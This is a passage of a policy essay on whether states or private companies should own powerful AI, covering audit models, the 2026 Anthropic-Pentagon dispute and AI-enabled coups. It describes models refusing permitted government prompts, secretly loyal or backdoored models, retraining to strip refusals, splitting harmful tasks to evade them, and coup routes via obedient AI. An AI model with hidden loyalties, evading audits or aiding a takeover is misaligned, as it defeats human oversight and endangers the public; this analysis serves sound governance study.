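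The contracts set targets for how quickly a crew must leave, and the county can fine a company for missing them, but there are no targets for survival. Private crews responded 8% faster than public ones and reached patients 7% faster, but their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, or about 420 extra deaths for each year of the service. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors suspect that the cause is staffing, since the private companies relied more on long hours and temporary workers and gave less training on the job. They estimate that the lost years of healthy life were worth considerably more than the money saved.

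The pattern closely matches the model but doesn't hold everywhere. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite earlier research that found lower mortality in Sweden's private nursing homes than in its public ones. They suggest choice may explain the difference, because a family can pick a nursing home but a patient cannot pick an ambulance.

Brazilian prisons are another exception, and more useful for thinking about audits. In the state of Paraná, companies ran some prisons under a government-appointed warden who worked on site. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, compared 13 prisons between 2001 and 2006. Fully public prisons cost about 10% more per inmate in 2004, the one year with usable figures. The privately operated prisons had fewer deaths and escapes, and their inmates received about as much legal help. They were also newer and smaller. The comparison adjusts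 for such differences, but 13 prisons are too few to rule out the effects of other differences.

*Private Entrepreneurs In Public Services*, a follow-up study, examined Brazilian prisons that the government had outsourced and then taken back. It found no evidence that quality had fallen under private operation, and it also credited the public supervisors.

### What an audit can change

An on-site warden makes some of the hidden harm costly to the private owner. To include this in the model, let p be the share of the harm that counts against the owner through fines, lawsuits or lost contracts. This term is not in Hart and colleagues' paper. The owner now cuts costs until c′ − p·b′ = 1.

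With δ = 1 and p = 0.5, the owner's cost-cutting effort falls from 4 to 1.78 and the total gain rises from 3.00 to 4.78. That is more than the state's 4.19, so the audit reverses the ranking. In this example, charging the owner for a little over a fifth of the harm is enough to reverse it.

The reversal depends on the other numbers. If the state manager were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the state's total would also be 4.78 and the two owners would tie. An audit that cost more than about 0.59 would also undo the reversal. Whatever the numbers, the argument for state ownership weakens as it becomes easier for outsiders to find and charge for harm.

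For AI, p is probably low, because auditors have to find the harm and prove it, and then a court or regulator has to make the company pay. Auditing experiments such as *AuditBench* test only the first step. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains from auditing tools in such experiments carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

A company can also move its cost cutting to areas auditors do not check. The Stockholm companies met the targets the county measured and did worse on what the county did not measure. An AI company could similarly do well on the published safety tests while spending less on monitoring its internal models. An audit that covers half the harms may therefore prevent much less than half the damage.

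The auditor has to be honest too. Cabral and colleagues model a prison company that offers the warden a bribe to overlook poor conditions. The warden refuses only if the risk of losing the job outweighs the bribe, and that risk depends on how likely outsiders are to learn about the conditions and have the warden replaced. In their formula, the pay needed to keep the warden honest doubles when the chance of exposure halves. Opacity lowers that chance, so the auditor of an opaque system needs either more pay or someone else who can check the audit.

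A conscientious owner would behave like an audited one. If a company's leaders voluntarily gave half as much weight to harm as to profit, the equation would be the same as with p = 0.5. Some AI companies claim to weigh harm voluntarily, and their charters allow it. But outsiders cannot see how much weight the leaders give to harm, and that weight may fall over time. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predict "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal safeguards slowly erode a company's social mission. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted, since Microsoft and the staff got Sam Altman reinstated after the nonprofit board dismissed him. An audit is a firmer basis for trust because it does not depend on the leaders' intentions.

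Tran argues that when nobody can fully explain a system, authority passes to whoever certifies and audits it. If the government certifies and audits private companies, their p is only as good as the government. If the government owns the laboratory, it has to audit itself.

### Governments that do not mean well

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that the state wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions.

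A corrupt politician privatises too much. A company that owns a prison can expect half of the total gain when it negotiates the contract, so it will pay a large bribe to become the owner. A warden in a state prison can't expect such a share, because the government can replace the warden before signing anything, so nobody would pay much for the job. Hart and colleagues add that a lazy politician causes a similar problem, because privatisation locks in bad contracts that the politician did not bother to negotiate or enforce.

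A politician who wants to reward supporters privatises too little, because state employment provides jobs and generous wages to hand out in return for votes. In AI, corruption might mean officials selling a friendly company a lucrative contract or a light audit, and patronage might mean officials filling a state laboratory with loyal staff.

Both problems waste money and lower quality, but neither does harm on the scale of Xinjiang. To include deliberate abuse, suppose there is a chance q that a state owner uses the system to do a great harm L. The state's expected total at δ = 1 is 4.19 − qL, compared with 3.00 for an unaudited private owner, so the two are equal when qL = 1.19. If the harm is 20, which is several times the total gain from the service, a 6% chance of abuse cancels the state's advantage, and if the harm is 200, a 0.6% chance does.

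This calculation is unfair to the state because a company's leaders might also commit such a harm. If they were just as likely to do it, the two risks would cancel and the original ranking would hold again. The comparison therefore depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Nobody has a good estimate of either, and the difference surely varies between countries. The case for private ownership is much stronger where courts are weak and there is no free press than where courts are strong and the press is free, as long as officials cannot give the company orders.

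The calculation also shows why people who agree on how states and companies ordinarily behave may still disagree about ownership. Those who worry mainly about careless products will compare the two totals, while those who worry mainly about tyranny will look only at qL, since a large enough L outweighs everything else.

### What the model leaves out

Hart and colleagues assume in their model that a bit more cost cutting never does more harm than it saves, and that both sides care only about average results. Neither assumption suits a disaster that might kill millions of people. A company that skips a safety test to save a few weeks could cause harm far greater than the saving. Adding qL represents deliberate catastrophe only crudely and doesn't cover accidents. Some harms also can't be undone, so people may reasonably refuse a gamble whose average result is favorable.

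Hart and colleagues call competition perhaps the most important issue that their model omits. In the simplest case, customers buy directly from many companies and can judge quality. Companies that offer poor quality must then charge less, and private ownership produces the ideal result. Hart and colleagues expect this to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care.

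Users of AI are often in the same position as the patients, so competition would help them less than the simplest case suggests. Competition may also make companies hurry, as in the commercial cases, and the model cannot represent a race.

The model also leaves out private owners who want power more than money. Hart and colleagues discuss this possibility separately, using the example of a company that owns a country's nuclear weapons. The company could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid a huge sum, or threaten to use them against the country. A general could try the same, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it becomes suspicious. It would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company, and by then it might be too late.

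This is a good argument for state control of armed forces, but it is weaker for AI. Governments do not always have to wait for a breach, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. The argument also assumes that somebody becomes suspicious in time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments have little oversight of the models that companies use internally, which would let a small group secretly prepare to seize power. If the head of government is seeking power, nobody may have the authority to dismiss them.

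### Whether opacity weakens every check

The equations represent audits with a single number, but owners face many kinds of checks. People often argue that opacity weakens all of them, because judges, legislators, journalists and customers cannot restrain what they do not understand.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks makes this argument about governments in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. She argues that AI adds a second layer of opacity to national security decisions that are already secret. Congress has few staff with the right expertise, and courts usually defer to the president on these matters. With AI, even the officials making the decisions cannot fully understand them. Deeks does not assume that officials are malicious. Secrecy can make honest people careless, and an opaque system makes it harder to work out who was responsible for a mistake.

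Outsiders can sometimes check a system without understanding how it works. Knutsson and Tyrefors found extra deaths without knowing why any particular ambulance crew had left a patient at home. They needed records of who had travelled in which ambulance and who had died. Similarly, someone could show that a benefits system rejects far too many eligible people without knowing how the model makes its decisions. Opacity most weakens checks that depend on reasons or intentions, such as proving in court that an official meant to discriminate. It interferes less with checks that count results, provided outsiders can get the data.

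For the argument to favour either owner, opacity must also weaken the checks on the other more. Deeks's proposals suggest one reason it might weaken the checks on states more. She lists American technology companies among the bodies that could restrain secret government uses of AI, since they know the systems and the government needs their cooperation. If the government owned the companies, that outside check would disappear. This last point is an inference from her argument, which does not concern nationalisation.

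### State secrets and trade secrets

Some people distrust state ownership because they think state secrets are harder to uncover than trade secrets. The law partly supports them. People who leak state secrets face harsher penalties, and judges are reluctant to question a government's claim that publishing a document would endanger the country, whereas they can order a company to hand over its secrets in a lawsuit.

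A state laboratory would probably be harder for the public to examine than a company, but a private company is harder for the government to examine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies now own most of the leading machines. It warns that governments may struggle to track progress in AI as a result, and that they increasingly lack data on the computing power in their own countries. State ownership would let officials see information they currently have to request. If the officials are trustworthy, this access is valuable because they can prevent harms that the public would learn about only afterwards.

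The two kinds of secrecy are also merging. Tran describes how governments have come to treat the details of advanced models as a security matter, so that publishing them looks like a vulnerability. Companies similarly cite safety as a reason to disclose less. A private laboratory that does secret work for the military may therefore have both kinds of protection, and its private ownership then makes little difference to the public.

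The argument holds when comparing a fully classified state project with an ordinary company. It applies much less to an open state project, such as a public research laboratory that publishes its results, or to a company with mostly secret government contracts.

### Whether a model would obey

Opacity could also make misuse harder. An owner who cannot tell why a model acts as it does cannot be sure it will carry out an illegal order. The model might refuse, make a mistake at a critical moment or reveal the plan, and these risks might deter a cautious owner.

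This argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence, though it has a human precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and that rulers have to avoid antagonising them too much. It predicts that AI will weaken this restraint by doing much of their work. Opacity might preserve a little of that restraint, since the ruler would be relying on systems whose loyalty is uncertain.

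An owner's uncertainty about whether a model will obey should deter a risky one-off attempt much more than everyday abuse. Routine repression can continue despite many errors, as it did in Xinjiang. If a surveillance model refused one request in ten, the police could send the request again or give it to another model. But one failure may expose a secret plot. If a plot needed ten separate orders and the model had an independent 95% chance of obeying each, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. At 99%, the figure would be about 90%, so the deterrent should weaken as models become more reliable.

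Refusals are also a limited obstacle, because the intended use of an answer is often unclear from the request. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that the same facial recognition methods can unlock a phone or support covert monitoring, and that journalists and stalkers may use the same techniques to build a profile of someone from public information. An abuser can therefore divide a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks. An owner with the weights can also retrain the model to remove the refusals.

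*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. The idea comes from the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants. This safeguard would help against an official who breaks the law in a democracy, but not against a ruler who can change the law first. An owner could also secretly train a version without it unless someone outside could check which version was running.

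Uncertainty about whether an opaque system will obey offers little reassurance, because an overconfident abuser may use it anyway and lose control of it, causing an accident as well as the abuse.

### Interpretability for owners and for auditors

Better interpretability seems an obvious solution to the problems that opacity causes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, explains how it could help. An auditor who could examine a model's internal workings might find rare but serious faults that ordinary tests miss. Regulators might use the same methods to check whether a company had kept its promises or a country was complying with a treaty. Because operators can record every input to a model and its internal state, an incident would be easier to investigate than an accident in most other industries.

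However, the review also describes understanding and controlling a network as "tightly linked". The researchers hope, for example, to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The review does not say so, but an owner could plausibly use similar methods to find and remove whatever makes a model refuse an illegal order. The owner could then inspect the model to confirm that it would obey, which would remove the uncertainty that might have deterred them from giving such an order.

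The owner would probably benefit before any auditor did, because outsiders usually need permission to look inside a model. Owners can also publish the reassuring findings and withhold the rest. The review warns that selective transparency can mislead people. It cites a 2023 example in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz falsely told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem.

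Interpretability might still help auditors more than abusive owners. An abusive owner can already make a model fairly obedient by retraining it and testing it many times, without understanding how it works. Auditors without internal access have a harder task, because a hidden loyalty may not show up in any test they think of. This argument is plausible for ordinary misuse. But for a plot that one failure would ruin, the owner also needs near certainty that the model will obey, which ordinary testing cannot provide.

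Using the numerical example as a rough guide, suppose better tools raise p from 0 to 0.5 for a private owner, which is worth 1.78 when δ = 1. Suppose they also make the owner more likely to attempt a harm of 20, because the owner can trust the model to cooperate. The public is worse off if the chance of an attempt rises by more than about 9 percentage points. If the harm is 200, a rise of 0.9 points is enough.

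The result could be much better if auditors got the tools and the access at the same time as the owner. A legislature could require this of a private company or a state laboratory, but it would find the requirement harder to enforce against an executive that can classify the results. Interpretability alone therefore does not settle whether a company or a state should own powerful AI, since it makes either owner safer if outsiders can use it and may make either more dangerous if they cannot.

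## A test case: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic's AI model, partly because nobody could see inside it. The customer was the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute shows more clearly than most what happens when the owner of a powerful model refuses a use that the state considers lawful. Two courts have ruled on it, and the government filed its internal record in public.

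### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these customers were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon had no complaint at first, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

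In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". In Hart's terms, the clause would have given the Pentagon the residual control rights, since it could then have done anything the law did not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on separate grounds in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to surveillance because "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and Congress had not written the existing laws with that in mind. Better models would eventually resolve the reliability problem, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

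The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the exceptions would have restricted it little in practice, and the two sides were mainly arguing about who had the right to decide.

The argument became more urgent after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Claude reportedly helped, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that cites Al Jazeera. An Anthropic executive then questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the Maduro raid. Nobody has established whether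 the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but defence officials began to ask whether they could rely on Claude during a mission.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national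 defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal reasons came later, in a four-page risk memo that Michael signed on 2 March. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

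The Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency dropped Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood.

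### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges under the second must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
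| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo as a reason the risk had grown. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that Michael had written a risk assessment that the rules assign to the department's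 intelligence chief. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority's ruling did not depend on Anthropic having acted in bad faith. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company "manipulates" a product when it deliberately trains the product to refuse tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered the risk a "certainty" under that definition. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

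The two readings of the statutes can both be right, since only one of the laws requires an adversary. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, though Lin was also judging much broader measures. A refused contract term is a good explanation for removing Claude from military systems, but not for making a housing regulator stop using it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words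 point to other threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" into one law and "adversary" into the other, and presumably intended the difference to matter.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

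### The black box as evidence

The government made two arguments about control. First, Michael accused Anthropic in his memo of seeking "an operational veto" by setting terms stricter than the law. As an example, he said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. The worry is reasonable, because a commander whose ship is under attack by a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company to answer the telephone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions, and Michael's example concerned an exception that Anthropic had offered to allow.

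The other argument was about restrictions the Pentagon might not know about. Michael wrote that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what the military types into it. Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against this, and by late March it had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Fortune (2026) reported that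 at a hearing in July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them.

Lin was unpersuaded because the argument was not specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust the company. Lin wanted an articulable reason to expect sabotage and found none in the months of polite negotiation.

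She may have trusted the testing too much, though the government gave her little reason to doubt it. The Pentagon tests a new model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing the answers with a baseline. In the auditing experiments described earlier, auditors who could only talk to a model usually missed what researchers had planted in it. A supplier might well be able to hide a restriction from such tests.

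But any supplier could secretly sabotage its models, including one that had accepted every term the Pentagon proposed. A company that argues openly for its restrictions for months is an unlikely suspect. If the Pentagon took its own argument seriously, it would demand the weights and training records of all its suppliers, or train its own models. Even a government laboratory would only reduce the danger, since one of its engineers could sabotage a model too.

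The D.C. Circuit majority relied mainly on the restrictions Anthropic admitted to. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing what some government users asked. Lin's order describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

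What the majority fears could happen without any deceit by Anthropic. A model trained to refuse autonomous killing might also refuse something similar that the contract allows, such as aiming a missile-defence system that a person supervises. Nobody can tell from the weights exactly what the model will refuse, so the Pentagon could find out only by testing many cases.

Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov, which seems to contradict Katsas. Both could be right, because the policy governs how the military uses a model it already has, while training shapes the next one.

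The judges therefore differed over which side uncertainty about the model should count against. Lin required the government to give evidence before it acted against a supplier. The majority treated weighing a new technology's risks as the Secretary's job, so uncertainty about Claude counted against Anthropic. In the reported passages of her dissent, Henderson relied on Anthropic having announced its limits, a test that works only for restrictions the buyer knows about. The majority's approach is more worrying for other companies, because no developer can prove exactly where its model will refuse. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns of the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

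Anthropic's warnings have also been used against it. In November a think tank allied with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). A court that accepted this argument would give companies a reason to say less about what might go wrong.

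### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal kept two permissions out of its contract, but the company could not check whether the military followed the terms. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the only monitor on Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not access. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would probably not have known. The military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

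The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the published wording tied those limits largely to existing law and the department's own policies. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the same "all lawful" standard a few days earlier. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo, according to Mowshowitz.

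One company's refusal therefore does little to stop a use of AI that its competitors will permit. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still wanted the business.

Even so, Anthropic's refusal forced the government to defend its demand in public and before judges. Officials in a state laboratory would have found it much harder to force such a defense. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs, and the government can replace a director who objects. As a private company, Anthropic had its own lawyers, other customers and constitutional rights it could enforce, which allowed it to resist but did not ensure that it would win.

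The government punished Anthropic without holding any shares in it, because it was a large customer and could put pressure on thousands of contractors. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could bear the harm, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, the largest ever according to Adevărul. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have accepted the clause before the deadline.

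Anthropic's technological lead also helped it, because the government still needed what it made even while wanting to punish it. Within weeks of the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

### Who should decide

The best case for the Pentagon rests on democracy, since voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, while Amodei is unelected. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls it "reverse regulation" when private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology. It accepts that such restrictions are common and generally legal, but objects to companies settling basic questions of privacy and national security. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal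 Court’s Ruling*, adds the military's practical concern that commanders can't be sure what they can count on if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might not like another owner's. By his own account, Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people admired that decision and others thought it a disgrace, but either way one businessman made it for a country at war.

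Anthropic can reply that it never claimed the right to command anything. In his February statement Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Declining to sell something is an ordinary freedom, and it matters more when the law is out of date, as Amodei argued it is on surveillance. A democracy also benefits when some of the people asked to build a tool can refuse. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media.

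These positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. The Pentagon has the right to decide how its forces fight and to buy from whoever agrees to its terms, and Anthropic has the right to turn down the contract. Neither right required the government to bar the company from unrelated work or threaten to compel it. The Pentagon's stated reasons have also shifted. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software to develop weapons. But RedState, which supported neither exception, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

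A supplier the government could not replace would be a harder case. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country's networks, its freedom to decline would amount to the veto Hegseth complained of, and elected officials would have a strong claim to overrule it. But Hegseth said in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

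## Seizing power with AI, and whether one project is riskier than several

The Pentagon could work around Anthropic's refusal because other companies were willing to supply it. The number of developers matters even more for the most serious form of owner misuse, in which people who control AI use it to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the AI strategy research group Forethought, explains how that might happen. It considers systems that would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that could also control robots. Nobody had built such a system in 2025, but many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible that one would exist within five to ten years.

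### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and on the officials who collect taxes and the workers who keep power stations running. The same dependence restrains people who want to become dictators.

There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups using the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers want to avoid fighting their colleagues, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small force can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it will win. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there expect one another to stay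 loyal to the constitution.

Plotters also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

Forethought argues that AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants would have far fewer people to persuade, and could replace striking workers. Davidson suggests that the machines might need to replace only a tenth of the army if the rest stood aside.

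### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would make such a takeover easier, and they do not help a president and a chief executive equally.

One is AI that openly serves whoever runs an institution. Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with machines during a crisis, and the president insists that the machines obey the commander-in-chief. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, but machines will refuse only if someone has built them to, and officers may not trust software to judge what is legal. Davidson thinks the US Constitution's design is clearly at odds with a personal robot army, but its framers never considered one, and he is not confident that the text forbids it.

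Heads of state are best placed to use AI to seize power, because they have a legitimate claim to obedience and can assert it in public. A chief executive has no authority over an army, but could demand the same obedience from AI that does the company's research, and then do without employees who might object.

Secret loyalties in AI are more useful to a chief executive than to a president, who could also benefit from them but would need them less. A chief executive controls how the company builds its models but could not openly ask a government to buy machines that serve the company's boss. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so a loyalty hidden in a company's internal models might spread to systems it later sells to the armed forces.

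Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme persistently on someone else's behalf. They expect this may change soon, and they consider all the defences underdeveloped, including securing computers, checking training data, auditing models and monitoring them in use. Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that awareness, at least, has kept growing.

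Exclusive access means that a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Company executives have it by default, since their firms use new models internally before releasing them. A head of state has to get it by pressuring a company or taking over development. Either could use such models to plan political strategy, produce propaganda, find weaknesses in the law or break into military systems.

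Someone who is neither president nor company founder can also gain these advantages. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the US government merges all frontier development into a single project and appoints a scientist to lead it. He replaces his staff with AI that obeys only him and tampers with the systems the army buys. Nobody outside the project can detect the tampering, and he eventually overthrows the president. In this scenario, state ownership does not prevent the coup, and the state's monopoly makes it easier.

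### Reasons to doubt a coup would work

Other people could use AI of similar quality to expose the plot or defend themselves, so much depends on how large a lead anyone gets. Their AI would help less against a president who controls the army's robots, because they couldn't install it on those robots, however good it was.

The corporate route also faces technical obstacles. Davidson points out that an army would run on hundreds of specialised systems, and that contractors and military security staff would inspect many of them. He thinks it may be impossible for one company to keep hidden control over all of them. A plotter could also be discovered later, since a better test might reveal the hidden loyalty in an old copy of the model years afterwards.

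Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that an executive who had given a model a secret loyalty would know that models can have hidden aims, and would have to wonder whether this one had aims of its own. Filan thought that even a 5% chance of handing the country to a misaligned AI should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies may release models widely despite a similar risk, and that the plotter might have better tests than anyone else. But he agreed that a plotter who worried about misalignment would hesitate to push the model into the army, which gives some hope.

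Forethought's proposed remedy is AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law requires. Filan added that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, which an army of machines that always enforced existing law might have prevented. Davidson conceded that a simple version of the rule might lock in too much.

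When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether to add the presidential and corporate routes together. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not which arrangement would be safer. He thought countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, were at very large risk because their leaders have removed most of the checks on their power.

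### Who runs the projects, and how many there are

Whether the government should run AI is a separate question from how many projects there should be, though people who worry about takeovers often start with the first. A government can have rival laboratories, as the United States has had for nuclear weapons since 1952, when Livermore joined Los Alamos, and a private market can end up with a single dominant company. Who would be most likely to attempt a takeover depends on both the owner and the number of projects.

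| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| State control | A national project absorbs the leading developers. The head of state or the project's director could get exclusive access. | Rival government laboratories check one another, but a head of state may command them all. |
| Private control | One company pulls far ahead or buys its rivals. Its chief executive has exclusive access and could hide a model's loyalties. | Companies compete, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now. More executives could try, but each has rivals, and a government can choose among suppliers. |

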